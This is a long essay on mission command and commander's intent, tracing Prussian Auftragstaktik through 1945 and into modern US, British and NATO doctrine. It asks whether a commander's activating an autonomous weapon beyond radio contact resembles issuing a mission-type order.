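# Mission Command and Commander's Intent as a Precedent for Delegating Lethal Judgment to Machines

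## Lethal decisions when the commander cannot be reached

Mission command is a way of running an army in which superiors tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them choose how. It took shape in the nineteenth-century Prussian army, and most Western armies now say they follow it. The problem it addresses is older. Commanders send units out of sight, messages get lost, and by the time a unit meets the enemy the situation may no longer be the one its commander expected. Someone on the spot then has to act without asking, which can mean deciding whether to kill.

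The same problem now comes up with weapons. If an armed drone loses its radio link behind enemy lines, its operator can no longer see through its camera or call it back. The convoy it was sent to attack may meanwhile turn off the road into a village. Most of today's drones would crash or drift away. But a drone whose software can pick out and attack a target unaided may strike in the village street, without any person having made that choice at that moment. Some writers on military affairs argue that armies have long used mission command to cope with absent commanders, and that a commander can send out a machine in much the same way.

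### Detailed orders and mission-type orders

Armies have used two kinds of orders to guide units that cannot reach their commander. A detailed order prescribes actions for the subordinate to carry out as written, while a mission-type order sets a task and its purpose and lets the subordinate choose the method.

Suppose a division is withdrawing west across a river, and a lieutenant is sent to the bridge with a platoon and explosives. A detailed order might require the lieutenant to reach the bridge by 0500, set charges on the second pier, and fire them at 0600. A mission-type order might give the lieutenant the task of keeping enemy armour from crossing before noon so that the division can get away. At 0530 the radios fail, and at 0600 two of the division's battalions are still on the far bank. Following the detailed order would strand them. Under the mission-type order, the lieutenant can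 work out that the bridge has to stand a while longer, because blowing it up was only a means of saving the division.

The example favors mission-type orders, but detailed orders make it easier for a commander to coordinate many units. The artillery can shell the bridge approaches at 0610 only if the gunners know that the platoon will have left by then, and a subordinate who improvises may wreck a plan they cannot see from the riverbank. Commanders who rely on mission-type orders give up some of this predictability so that their units can keep working after the plan has failed.

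*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a chapter by Australian researchers on soldiers who work with robots, describes a scale that runs from one person holding all the rights to decide to everyone holding them equally, and finds that most real forces borrow from both ends. It quotes Australian doctrine, which sums up the principle of the mission-type order as "what not how". The "why" matters just as much, and commanders usually convey it in a commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state they want. Subordinates who depart from the letter of an order to serve that intent, like the lieutenant who leaves the bridge standing at 0600, show what soldiers call disciplined initiative.

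### Command, control and delegation

Much of the argument about machines depends on the difference between command and control, though soldiers say the two as a single term. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, a commander holds responsibility, authority and accountability, and commands by making decisions and leading. Control is narrower, covering only authority over part of what subordinate units do while they carry out orders. Roughly, command means setting the purpose and being accountable for the result, while control means keeping the work on course.

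Engineers and officials also use "control" to mean something closer to the ability to intervene directly. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on artificial intelligence in national security, defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. When the radio fails, a commander loses control in this sense and most control in the doctrinal sense, but keeps command. The captain who sent the platoon to the bridge is still responsible for what it does there, which is one reason people who want to use weapons beyond radio range have begun to speak of commanding them.

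Delegation gives a subordinate authority to make decisions that would otherwise belong to the superior. In military thinking, the superior remains responsible for those decisions. Joey Gagnard, a columnist on defence technology, writes in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* that all responsibility for the mission remains with the commander, whether the commander delegates to people or to machines.

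Rules of engagement are standing limits, set by higher authority, on when and how troops may use force. They might forbid soldiers to fire on a vehicle whose occupants have done nothing hostile, or to use heavy weapons near a hospital. They are especially important when a unit loses contact with its commander, because they still bind its members.

Lethal judgment is the decision to use deadly force against a particular target or to hold fire. An order to keep the enemy from crossing a river authorises force in general terms, and the rules of engagement narrow it. Somebody must still judge whether the figures on the far bank at dawn are enemy engineers, stragglers from the platoon's own division or farmers looking for their animals. The captain cannot decide that the evening before, under either kind of order.

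### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most writers use the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon system. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the department's Directive 3000.09, classes a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". In military language, to engage a target is to attack it.

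The definition depends on what the human still has to do, and sets no minimum for the machine's sophistication. A munition that circles over a ten-kilometre square for an hour and dives on any radar transmitting on certain frequencies can meet it. This is a fixed-rule weapon, which attacks whatever meets preset conditions of target type, place and time. A future machine that received a goal and planned its own attack could also meet the definition. A weapon is still autonomous if a person at a screen can stop it, as long as it needs nothing more from that person to attack. A missile that steers itself to a target an operator has picked does not meet the definition and is usually called "semi-autonomous".

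*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, observes that the 2023 US policy closely follows the 2012 original and applies only to the Department of Defense, which leaves out the CIA. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that diplomats have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security commentary, complains that people in the American debate routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the definition should also cover software that chooses targets and assigns drones to them, since the decision to strike may come from that software rather than from the drone.

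The directive is under revision. In the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered a review every year after that. In late July the commentary in Just Security still described the update as pending, and no new text appears to have been published as of early December. The 2023 version is therefore the latest one known to the public, though the Pentagon could have replaced it without publishing the new version.

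In June a Pentagon official told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without a person's approval. People who write about these weapons usually say that a human is "in the loop" when the weapon needs that approval. The official's statement makes sense if the loop includes the person who switches the weapon on. Activation would then matter a great deal, since it may be the only decision a human makes.

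### Jamming and speed

Jamming makes it hard for an army to avoid this difficulty by keeping a person in contact with every weapon. Armed drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and nearly all of them depend on a continuous link to an operator who flies them, finds the target and triggers the attack. A single small drone, steered by a pilot who sees through its camera, can occupy three to six people, including a commander who makes the decision to attack. Jamming blocks the radio signal with noise and cuts the drone off from all of them, and hills, distance and the curve of the Earth can do the same. Most drones then crash or drift off course.

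An army whose drones are jammed can accept the losses, look for a link that is harder to break, or install enough software for the drones to finish their attacks alone. Armies have made some progress on the third option, and software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine. CSIS reported in 2026 that nobody had yet fielded a drone that could do the entire job by itself, from planning the route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia had come closest with the V2U. The same paper also says that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The two statements are consistent only if a drone can be fully autonomous in attacking a target but not in the rest of the job. Directive 3000.09 defines autonomy by the attack, so a weapon can qualify as autonomous well before it can do everything that a human crew does.

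Even a commander who can be reached may have too little time to decide. A missile that comes over the horizon 24 kilometres from a ship, flying at 300 metres per second, arrives in 80 seconds. In that time the crew has to notice it, check that it is not a friendly aircraft, and fire. If a dozen arrive together, nobody can consider them one by one. The captain has to decide earlier whether to switch the ship's defences to automatic and under what conditions they will fire.

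Similar worries have spread from defence to attack. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 testified that human approval may not be enough to secure human control. They said that as artificial intelligence does more of the work of identifying and recommending targets, people have less time to step in. Their concern extended beyond weapons that choose their own targets. An officer who has a few seconds to accept or reject a target on a screen formally makes the decision but may have no means of checking it.

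Jamming and speed both push the last useful human decision back to a time before the attack, when nobody yet knows exactly what the weapon will encounter. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon must settle in advance what it may attack, where, and for how long. The comparison with mission command is appealing because a commander who issues a mission-type order also tries to govern events in advance, without knowing what the subordinate will find.

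Gagnard's Cipher Brief column states directly that autonomy lets a commander delegate control to a machine while keeping command. Its sample instructions sound like orders to a patrol. At the mild end, a machine might be told to find the enemy within a defined area. At the other end, it might be told to "Identify and destroy targets in [defined area]", an instruction Gagnard reserves for intense fighting against an equal opponent where no civilians are present. The column is an opinion piece and offers no evidence that a machine would interpret such an instruction as a patrol leader would.

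Much of the international debate has centered on meaningful human control, the view that a human must keep enough oversight of a weapon, and enough ability to intervene, to be truly in charge of its attacks. Hepworth and colleagues think this ties the human too closely to the machine's every move. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, under which a machine may act alone within the bounds of a human commander's intent. When they ask whether a machine could satisfy each principle of mission command, they answer "Yes and No" for several, depending on what the machine can do and what role it has.

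Institutions are acting before the theory is settled. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating, although a new command of this rank needs authority from Congress. In its first years the command may do less with autonomous weapons than its name suggests. The mission statement in the memo is mostly about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and an unmanned system that a pilot controls by radio is not an autonomous weapon. Still, officers in such a headquarters will have to decide what they are doing when they activate an autonomous weapon.

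The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which leaves no obvious place in it for a weapon. Hepworth and colleagues, however, see machines moving from tools towards teammates. Activating a weapon that will select its own targets beyond the commander's reach could be like sending the lieutenant to the bridge with a purpose and the authority to pursue it. It could also be more like issuing a detailed order that nobody can amend, or firing a shot that takes several hours to land.

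## Auftragstaktik in the Prussian and German armies, 1858 to 1945

Mission command descends from a Prussian and German practice now called Auftragstaktik. The word joins *Auftrag*, a task together with its purpose, to *Taktik*, which here means that the subordinate chooses how to carry out the task. The literal translation, "mission tactics", is misleading, because Auftragstaktik is a method of leadership that generals applied to whole campaigns as well as to skirmishes. The historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article for the Australian Army's research centre, says the word first appeared in German military publications in the 1890s. Sonnenberger (2015), in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, a thesis by a German lieutenant colonel, traces it only to 1906. The practice is decades older than the name. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing*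 (2023), German officers at the time of the 1870 war with France spoke of *Selbständigkeit*, or independence. Rickard, a writer on command doctrine, says the word Auftragstaktik does not appear even in the army's 1933 manual on leading troops.

Historians disagree about when the practice began because it had no settled name. Kolář and Rak (2018), in *Auftragstaktik*, start from October 1806, when Napoleon routed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt. They credit Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff from 1857, with turning the lessons of that defeat into a system of command. Vandergriff (2018), in *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik*, also begins with the reformers who rebuilt the army after Jena, above all Gerhard von Scharnhorst. Robert Citino, an American historian, sees an unbroken tradition going back to the seventeenth century. Stephan Leistenschneider, whose German study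 Stahel treats as the standard work on the origins, thinks Scharnhorst provided only a starting point and dates Auftragstaktik from a cabinet order of December 1858. Schuurman (2019), in *A Game of Contexts*, also finds substantial changes in the army around 1860, but cites the historian Dierk Walter against the idea of a clean break.

The infantry regulations suggest why both dates have defenders. According to Sonnenberger, the 1812 edition had a chapter advising that a skirmisher is usually on his own and needs judgment, cunning and self-confidence. The 1847 edition was nearly twice as long and kept that chapter, but the rest of it prescribed fixed formations. The reformers after Jena therefore had the idea, but for half a century the army mostly confined it to skirmishers.

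### The order of 1858

In 1858 Prince William became regent of Prussia in place of his ailing brother and began reforming the army. He gave much of the work to Albrecht von Roon, a fairly junior major-general who wanted to make the army less rigid. On 16 December the regent issued the cabinet order that officers later called the "Magna Charta of Independence". In the passage that Leistenschneider quotes, William was concerned more with morale and training than with battle. He complained that superiors who intervened too early took the joy out of their subordinates' service and made it impossible to train them in independence. He said this also harmed the superiors, who kept doing their previous job instead of preparing for a higher one. He told his generals to oppose "this evil" vigorously.

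Prince Friedrich Karl of Prussia, a former pupil of Roon's, commanded III Army Corps and put the order into effect there. He then boasted in an essay on the spirit of the Prussian officer that no other army had developed such independence from above.

The same essay contains the best-known story about Auftragstaktik. A high-ranking general rebukes a staff officer who has calmly carried out an order, telling him that the king made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey. Later retellings make the man a major, which fits, since the German *Stabsoffizier* means any officer of major's rank or above, whether or not he works on a staff. But Friedrich Karl gives no names and does not explain what the order was, and Stahel calls the passage "somewhat cryptic". The story is good evidence of what a Prussian corps commander thought worth repeating to other officers, but weak evidence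 that the rebuke ever happened.

### Königgrätz and Moltke's teaching

Prussia fought Denmark in 1864, Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 and 1871. The Battle of Königgrätz in Bohemia, which decided the war with Austria, became the Prussian army's model of disciplined initiative.

On the evening of 2 July 1866, patrols of the Prussian First Army found what they took for a large part of the Austrian army near the town. Friedrich Karl, who now commanded First Army, decided to attack in the morning. His aide woke Moltke at royal headquarters with the news. Moltke judged that the entire Austrian army was there and that First Army would not beat it alone. He and the king decided that First Army should hold the Austrians in front while Second Army marched against their right flank. The plan would work only if Second Army's troops arrived before First Army gave way.

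On his way, the aide who carried this decision left a letter at the headquarters of Albert von Bonin's I Corps, permitting Bonin to advance before orders came from his direct superior. Bonin waited for the orders anyway, and his leading troops did not move until 0930. Constantin von Alvensleben, who led troops of the 1st Guards Division, acted without such permission. His division commander had just ordered him to take up a defensive position and go no further. Then Eduard von Fransecky, whose 7th Division was close to defeat in a wood called the Swiepwald, asked him for help. Alvensleben went without waiting for a new order and brought relief when the crisis came around noon. The king gave him Prussia's highest decoration for bravery.

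According to the General Staff, Alvensleben marched to the sound of the guns, as an old soldiers' rule required. Sonnenberger points to a 1903 biography that gives more weight to Fransecky's request. If the biographer was right, Alvensleben acted on new information that his division commander may not have had when he ordered the halt. That would make Alvensleben's disobedience easier to defend than if he had acted on instinct.

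The General Staff chose the case for teaching, so the case is weak evidence of how often officers behaved like Alvensleben. Its examples also included a failure. In February 1864, Prince Friedrich Karl attacked the Danish-held town of Missunde a day early and failed, with nearly 200 casualties. Moltke had thought beforehand that a river crossing there would be very difficult. The General Staff's published account still praised the prince for deciding independently.

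Moltke set out the reasoning in his 1869 instructions for commanders of large units. Situations change quickly in war, so a commander should "order no more than is absolutely necessary" and avoid planning beyond what he can foresee. The higher the headquarters, the shorter and more general its orders should be, with each level below adding only the detail it needs. Moltke thought it absurd for an officer to wait for orders when nobody could give any, but he added that, as a rule, an officer does most good by carrying out his superior's will.

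Karl von Steinmetz, who commanded First Army against France in 1870, showed why Moltke needed to add it. Moltke wanted him to concentrate around Tholey, on the right of Second Army, and later strike the French in the flank. Steinmetz instead advanced directly on the French at Spicheren, across the roads that Moltke had reserved for Second Army, and cut its main body off from its advance troops. The Prussians won at Spicheren, losing two men for every one the French lost, but Moltke lost his chance to surround the enemy near the border. For Moltke, the right amount of freedom depended on how closely the parts of a plan had to be coordinated. He responded to Steinmetz's move by giving explicit orders and deciding himself which army could use which road. Later in August, when the armies no longer had to move so closely together, he went back to general directives.

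Many of his officers, by contrast, showed too little independence. On the eve of the battle of Gravelotte that same month, Lieutenant-General August von Goeben wrote that he kept having to tell his subordinate generals to act independently.

### The normal-tacticians and the regulations of 1888 and 1906

After 1871, officers argued for more than thirty years about how much freedom a junior leader should have. Both sides agreed that infantry had to spread out, because modern rifles and artillery killed too many men in close formation, and that a captain could no longer see or shout to a whole company. Wilhelm von Scherff, Albert von Boguslawski and others, whom contemporaries called "normal-tacticians", concluded that the army needed standard formations and detailed orders to keep scattered troops working together. According to *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, a history of the dispute, Sigismund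 von Schlichting thought that officers who could no longer control their platoons closely should give them mission-type orders instead.

Stahel thinks the normal-tacticians had a reasonable case. They doubted that anyone could decentralise something as complicated as a modern infantry attack without losing the mass and firepower that made it work. They also expected officers to claim more freedom than the army meant to give them, as some generals did in the Second World War.

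The infantry regulations of 1888 nevertheless adopted Schlichting's view. A battalion commander now had to assign missions to the companies, and could overrule a captain only when an obvious mistake or misunderstanding risked pulling the battle in the wrong direction. In the foreword, Emperor William II threatened to retire officers who restricted the leeway that the regulations deliberately left. He wanted punishment for breaches of the drill rules, but only instruction for officers who misunderstood the part on battle.

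The argument continued until the Germans had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, and the regulations of 1906 confirmed the outcome. They required a subordinate to disobey or alter an order that events had made obsolete, report what he had done, and take full responsibility for it. The drafters warned against arbitrary decisions and a "know-it-all" manner, but they considered failing to act worse than choosing the wrong action.

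Sonnenberger, working from present-day German doctrine, offers a test for when a situation has changed enough to justify abandoning a mission. The subordinate asks whether the commander would have given the same mission had he known how things would develop. If the answer is no, and the subordinate has no time or means to ask the commander, he may abandon the mission but must still serve the commander's intent. The test requires him to work out how the commander would have reasoned about facts the commander never had.

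Prussian officers could attempt this because they had spent years learning how their superiors thought. They practised with wargames, which the army had used since early in the century and took up in earnest after 1860. In the usual form, which Schuurman describes, an umpire gave two teams in separate rooms a situation, a force and a mission. The teams sent in written orders turn by turn, and everyone discussed the decisions afterwards. Dice and tables settled the fighting until 1876, when Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a senior staff officer, published a version in which the umpire judged who had won instead and had to give his reasons in the discussion. He borrowed the method from staff rides, exercises in which officers commanded imaginary troops over real ground. After enough of these sessions, an officer knew what his superiors considered a good decision, so they could leave much of that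 out of their orders.

Officers also had to believe that an honest mistake would not ruin them. The emperor's foreword and the praise for Missunde encouraged that belief, but Schuurman notes that in later decades a poor performance in a peacetime wargame could end a career.

Officers still had to obey the purpose of an order, so they had to know what it was. The Swiss historian Marco Sigg has written the fullest study of how the German army applied Auftragstaktik. In a 2011 magazine article, *Auftragstaktik*, he writes that the superior's aim has to be unambiguous and that superior and subordinate have to trust each other and talk openly. In 1914 the German army's top commander met few of these conditions.

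### Hentsch's drive to the Marne

In August 1914 Germany sent seven armies against France and Belgium. The strongest were to wheel through Belgium and attack the French from the north. The chief of the General Staff was now Moltke's nephew, also named Helmuth von Moltke, who directed the armies from Koblenz and then from Luxembourg. According to *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, his headquarters had one radio transmitter for all seven armies, and messages often arrived up to 24 hours late. Signals from the Eiffel Tower usually drowned out the German ones.

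In a directive of 2 September, Moltke announced that he intended to push the French south-east, away from Paris. He told Alexander von Kluck's First Army to follow behind Second Army and guard the flank on the Paris side. A *Timeline* of the campaign's command failures records that Kluck left a single corps facing Paris and swung the rest of his army south-east to hit the French in the flank. Moltke's purpose conflicted with the task he had given Kluck, and Kluck chose to pursue the purpose. But the flank guard was needed because the French were gathering a new army around Paris, and on 5 September it attacked the corps that Kluck had left behind.

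Moltke had by then ordered First and Second Armies to turn and face Paris. Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, head of his intelligence section, brought the order to First Army and told Kluck's staff that the turn "need not be hurried". In *The Hentsch Inquiry* (1922, republished by a history site in 2024), the British general Edmonds finds nothing unusual in this. By a custom dating from the war of 1870, General Staff liaison officers could explain the chief's orders and even give orders in his name, because everyone assumed that these officers knew his mind.

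By 8 September the armies were fighting along the Marne, a gap had opened between First and Second Armies, and Moltke had no clear picture of the battle. He stayed in Luxembourg, more than 150 miles from Kluck, and sent Hentsch with oral instructions on a round trip by car of some 400 miles to five army headquarters.

Accounts of those instructions differ on whether Hentsch himself could decide that the army should retreat. Hentsch wrote that Moltke had charged him to order a general retreat "in case of necessity", with full powers to speak for the supreme command. An army inquiry, whose findings Erich Ludendorff signed in May 1917, found that Hentsch was only to direct the movements of troops on the right wing so as to close the gap, and only if they had already begun to fall back.

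Hentsch spent the night of 8 September at the headquarters of Second Army. Early the next morning its commander, Karl von Bülow, decided to withdraw behind the Marne. Hentsch agreed, drove on to First Army and, after talking to its chief of staff that afternoon, ordered it to retreat as well. Kluck later protested in his memoirs, excerpted in *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914* (1920), that the supreme command had imposed the retreat on him. Hentsch did give the order in the supreme command's name. Sonnenberger attributes the decision to Moltke himself, but according to the inquiry, Bülow and Hentsch made it together while Moltke was in Luxembourg.

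The inquiry cleared Hentsch, finding that Bülow's independent decision had met the condition in Hentsch's instructions. It left later historians to judge whether the retreat had been necessary. Its finding is the best evidence available but not conclusive. Moltke had died the year before and could not testify, and Hentsch, who was with Second Army when Bülow decided, may have helped bring about the condition that gave him his authority. The retreat ended Germany's hope of a quick victory, and the two sides dug in.

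*The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4*, a critical account of the campaign, blames misuse of Auftragstaktik. Moltke did not meet any of his army commanders between 2 August and 11 September. In Lorraine he wanted Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria to fall back and draw the French into a trap, and sent an officer to explain this without a written directive or a map. Rupprecht replied that headquarters should either give him freedom or direct him step by step, and then attacked. By contrast, when the French general Charles Lanrezac twice refused to counterattack, Moltke's counterpart, Joseph Joffre, drove 189 kilometres to Lanrezac's headquarters, ready to dismiss him. Lanrezac then attacked.

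The younger Moltke's failings were real, but this explanation understates the method's own faults. If victories count in favour of Auftragstaktik and defeats count as misuse of it, no battle can count against it. Ångström (2025), in *Det alla officerare borde känna till om uppdragstaktik*, a Swedish review of Sigg's book, warns of the same circularity and praises Sigg for judging the method separately from the outcome of battles. Kluck acted much as the 1906 regulations encouraged officers to act. He went wrong because his move depended on what other armies were doing, and he knew too little about them. The elder Moltke had dealt with the same difficulty in 1870 by limiting his generals' freedom.

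### Radio, and what officers did in practice

Trench warfare made the problem of slow messages worse. Colonel Fritz von Lossberg worked out that in battle a report took eight to ten hours to get from the front line to division headquarters, and an order took as long to come back. In the winter of 1916 the army therefore allowed front-line battalion commanders to withdraw, counterattack and take charge of reinforcements without asking. Sonnenberger sees this as Auftragstaktik reaching further down the army. Stahel, however, cites a recent study suggesting that trench warfare reduced the practice from 1917 onward, and says the question needs more research.

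Between the wars, according to Stahel, some officers argued that Auftragstaktik was no longer needed because commanders could now talk to distant units by radio. They did not dispute that it had worked in the past. The 1933 manual kept the subordinate's freedom to change a mission but added an explicit duty to report the change. Sonnenberger connects this duty with the spread of radio.

Sigg's research suggests that the sceptics were partly right. His book covers 1869 to 1945 and examines three infantry divisions on the Eastern Front in detail. He found little independent action at the lower levels. Better communications and the habit of leading from the front let senior officers direct their subordinates so closely that independence was seldom possible or even necessary. Ångström summarises the finding by calling Auftragstaktik an emergency solution. German commanders normally planned in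 detail and led through a strict hierarchy, and subordinates acted alone when they would otherwise miss an opportunity or could not reach their superior.

A training official in the reserve army put figures on this in 1944: "Deviation from the order 5%, adherence to it 95%." The figures were a rule of thumb rather than a count. The three divisions Sigg studied were mostly on the defensive in 1942 and 1943, so units in a fast advance may have behaved differently. Sonnenberger tells of a staff sergeant in the Caucasus in 1942 whose platoon had orders to protect a battalion's flank. When the battalion's attack stalled, the sergeant left that task, went around the Soviet position and attacked it from behind. Sonnenberger calls such accounts "legion", but people remember and publish them because they are striking, so Sigg's study is a better guide to what was usual. If working radios explain why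 independence was rare, jamming should make it necessary more often.

Sigg found the opposite problem among senior commanders, who regularly went beyond their orders and sometimes against the intent behind them. Some famous examples come from the French campaign of May 1940. After crossing the Meuse, General Heinz Guderian pushed his tank corps west on 14 May without the approval of his superior, Paul von Kleist, and the next day he ignored an order to halt. When Kleist confronted him on 17 May, Guderian asked to be relieved, and Kleist agreed. Guderian was back in command hours later, with permission to send forward only strong reconnaissance forces and orders to leave his command post where it was. He went forward anyway and kept in touch with the command post by cable, so that German radio monitors would not notice how far he had gone. Erwin Rommel, commanding a tank division on Guderian's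 flank, drove a narrow corridor 120 kilometres into the French rear and lost contact with his superiors.

Because both men succeeded, their superiors largely forgave them. Stahel is harsher about the habit in general, writing that some senior officers did as they liked and claimed to be following their orders "to destroy the enemy", a purpose so broad that it could justify almost any attack. Sigg attributes the overreach to ambition, rivalry, resentment of higher authority and a constant overestimate of what an attack could achieve, and suspects that tank commanders had a special mentality. Stahel's own research on the panzer generals broadly supports Sigg, though Stahel adds that infantry and artillery generals could be just as aggressive. Guderian's cable also weakens the argument about radio, because better communications help a superior keep control only if the subordinate is willing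 to be found.

Hitler was much less tolerant of generals who retreated. On 16 December 1941 he forbade all withdrawals on the Eastern Front. Less than two weeks later Lieutenant General Hans von Sponeck was holding the Kerch peninsula in Crimea against Soviet landings. He twice asked to pull back, and his superior, Erich von Manstein, refused. When further Soviet divisions landed behind him on 29 December, Sponeck withdrew and reported it. At his court martial his lawyer argued that when an order no longer fits the situation, an officer may instead make a decision in line with his superior's known intent. The court had to ask what had changed since the last refusal, and whether Sponeck could assume that Manstein's general plan allowed a retreat. It sentenced him to death. Hitler reduced the sentence to six years in prison, and in 1944 Heinrich Himmler had him killed.

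### A method for winning battles

German officers before 1945 valued Auftragstaktik because they thought it made the army fight better. Stahel, following Sigg, contrasts this with the Bundeswehr, the army West Germany founded in 1955, which embraces Auftragstaktik mainly because it suits the ideal of the soldier as a "citizen in uniform". The Bundeswehr also attaches ethical and legal duties to the idea that the older army had not. The older method required an officer to work out what his commander's purpose demanded, but gave him no reason to ask whether that purpose was lawful or decent. The army that practised it also carried out criminal orders in the Soviet Union in 1941.

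A few officers gave humane reasons for disobeying. During the Soviet winter offensive of 1941–42, Lieutenant Colonel Werner von Raesfeld defied Hitler's order and led his battlegroup out through the last gap in a closing encirclement. Sonnenberger quotes his explanation that the Soviet breakthrough had made his mission obsolete and that he had a "human duty to prevent further loss of life", by which he meant the lives of his own men.

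## Mission command in American, British and NATO doctrine

The U.S. Army began copying Prussian methods long before 1945. General William T. Sherman toured Europe in 1871–72 to learn how the Germans had won their wars, and Emory Upton followed in 1876 and studied their staff system. Instructors at Fort Leavenworth, the army's school in Kansas, then reworked German textbooks for American readers. In *Commander's Intent*, a 1995 monograph for the army's staff college, Patterson calls the method "Americanization", in which an author took a German idea, wrote it up as his own and illustrated it with a Civil War battle. The army's current manual on the subject, *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), still uses a Civil War example as a model. It cites Ulysses Grant's letter of April 1864, in which Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and left him free to do it "in your own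 way".

### Was stated intent new in 1982?

Many American officers date commander's intent to August 1982, when the army published a new edition of FM 100-5, its main manual on operations. Patterson traces it instead to the Field Service Regulations of 1905, the army's first formal doctrine, and to Eben Swift, the Leavenworth instructor whose ideas shaped them. Swift wanted the supreme commander to explain his intentions before a battle and update them as it went on. He would do this in a letter of instruction, which had no fixed format. A separate field order gave troops short instructions to carry out with little change.

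The 1905 text supports Patterson. In a passage that ADP 6-0 reprints, it warned commanders against detailed instructions when the situation might change before an order arrived. It told them to stress the object and "leave open the means to be employed", which closely resembles Moltke's own advice.

The regulations, however, reserved the letter of instruction for formations larger than a division. The ordinary field order had a paragraph titled "Intentions of the Commanding Officer", but Swift wrote in 1906 that only the staff needed to know what the commander intended to do later. Staff officers posted around the battlefield would then issue new orders in the commander's name, much as Hentsch did on the Marne.

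Patterson is right that the idea of commander's intent was old, but the doctrine writers of 1982 expected fairly junior leaders to use it, which was much newer. Lieutenant Colonel Huba Wass de Czege, who worked on the US Army's 1982 manual, had not read Swift and took his definition of intent from the German army's doctrine of the day. His draft required subordinate commanders to understand fully what their next superior intended, and required superiors to trust their decisions on the spot. Most of this was cut from the published manual, which mentioned intent only in a section on mission orders, but it returned almost unchanged in the 1986 edition. Between the two editions, General Donn Starry, whose command had drafted the manual, explained the idea around the army, which may be why so many officers remembered it as part of the 1982 text.

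According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, Starry and his predecessor William DePuy took their leading examples from German forces that had fought outnumbered on the Eastern Front. The choice made sense because American generals expected to fight outnumbered in Europe too. But Sigg found little independent action at the lower levels of the three infantry divisions he examined on that front, so the Americans may have borrowed a practice that was rarer than they thought.

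The British Army followed in the late 1980s. General Sir Nigel Bagnall had commanded NATO's Northern Army Group in West Germany before he became professional head of the army in 1985. He wanted a mobile defence in which formations could respond to a Soviet breakthrough without waiting for instructions. The army published its first formal statement of doctrine in 1989.

### The manuals in force in late 2026

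American usage has changed twice since then. In 2011 the army replaced the phrase "command and control" with "mission command". Roosevelt's *Army Doctrine Change Reflects Commander-Centric Operations* described the change as putting people in charge rather than technology. The following year General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, issued a white paper urging all the services to adopt mission command. By then the army was using the term for a philosophy, a category of staff work and the equipment that supported it, and officers disagreed about what mission command required of them.

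ADP 6-0, dated 31 July 2019, undid the change. It replaced two 2012 publications, restored "command and control" as the general term, and made mission command the army's approach to it, which leaves decisions to subordinates as far as is "appropriate to the situation". It also revised the list of principles. No later edition appears to have replaced it by December 2026, though one may be coming. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance issued in October by the army's vice chief of staff, calls for doctrine to follow a new scheme of operations built around faster decisions and strikes.

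NATO's current *Allied Joint Doctrine* (AJP-01), Edition F of December 2022, lists mission command as one of four tenets and describes it as "centralized intent and decentralized execution", which lets a force take calculated risks and adapt faster than its opponents. Sjøgren and Nilsson (2025), in *Multinational Mission Command*, regard the 2022 revision as raising mission command from an important part of NATO's command philosophy to the whole of it. NATO then aligned *AJP-3*, its manual on conducting operations, with the new doctrine in Edition D, which also updated the treatment of mission command. The British version, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations*, was first issued in 2017 and gained new national additions in January 2026.

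Britain adopts NATO's texts where it can and adds its own passages, which take precedence for British forces where the two differ. Its additions to AJP-01 call mission command "our empowering command philosophy". The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Land Power* (2023) makes it one of three tenets of land doctrine, along with combined arms and the "manoeuvrist approach", which means using strength against an enemy's weak points.

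### The seven principles and their German counterparts

ADP 6-0 rests mission command on seven principles, and each has a fairly close relative in the Prussian and German army.

| Principle | What ADP 6-0 asks for | Closest German practice before 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Leaders and soldiers who have trained until they can do their tasks to standard | Wargames and staff rides |
| Mutual trust | Confidence, built up through shared experience, that others will do their part | The emperor's promise in 1888 to instruct, not punish, officers who misunderstood the rules on battle |
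| Shared understanding | A common view of the situation and the purpose, starting from common schooling | Years of learning how one's superiors reasoned |
| Commander's intent | A brief statement of purpose and end state that soldiers two levels down can remember | The purpose contained in the *Auftrag* |
| Mission orders | Orders that stress the result and leave out the method | Moltke's rule of ordering no more than necessary |
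| Disciplined initiative | A duty to act within the intent when orders no longer fit | The 1906 rule on obsolete orders |
| Risk acceptance | Willingness to run a considered risk, but not to gamble | The 1906 view that inaction is worse than a wrong choice |

Some of the American wording is nearly a translation from the German. The 1941 FM 100-5, which ADP 6-0 quotes, said that inaction would bring more severe censure than an error of judgment, as the German infantry regulations had said in 1906.

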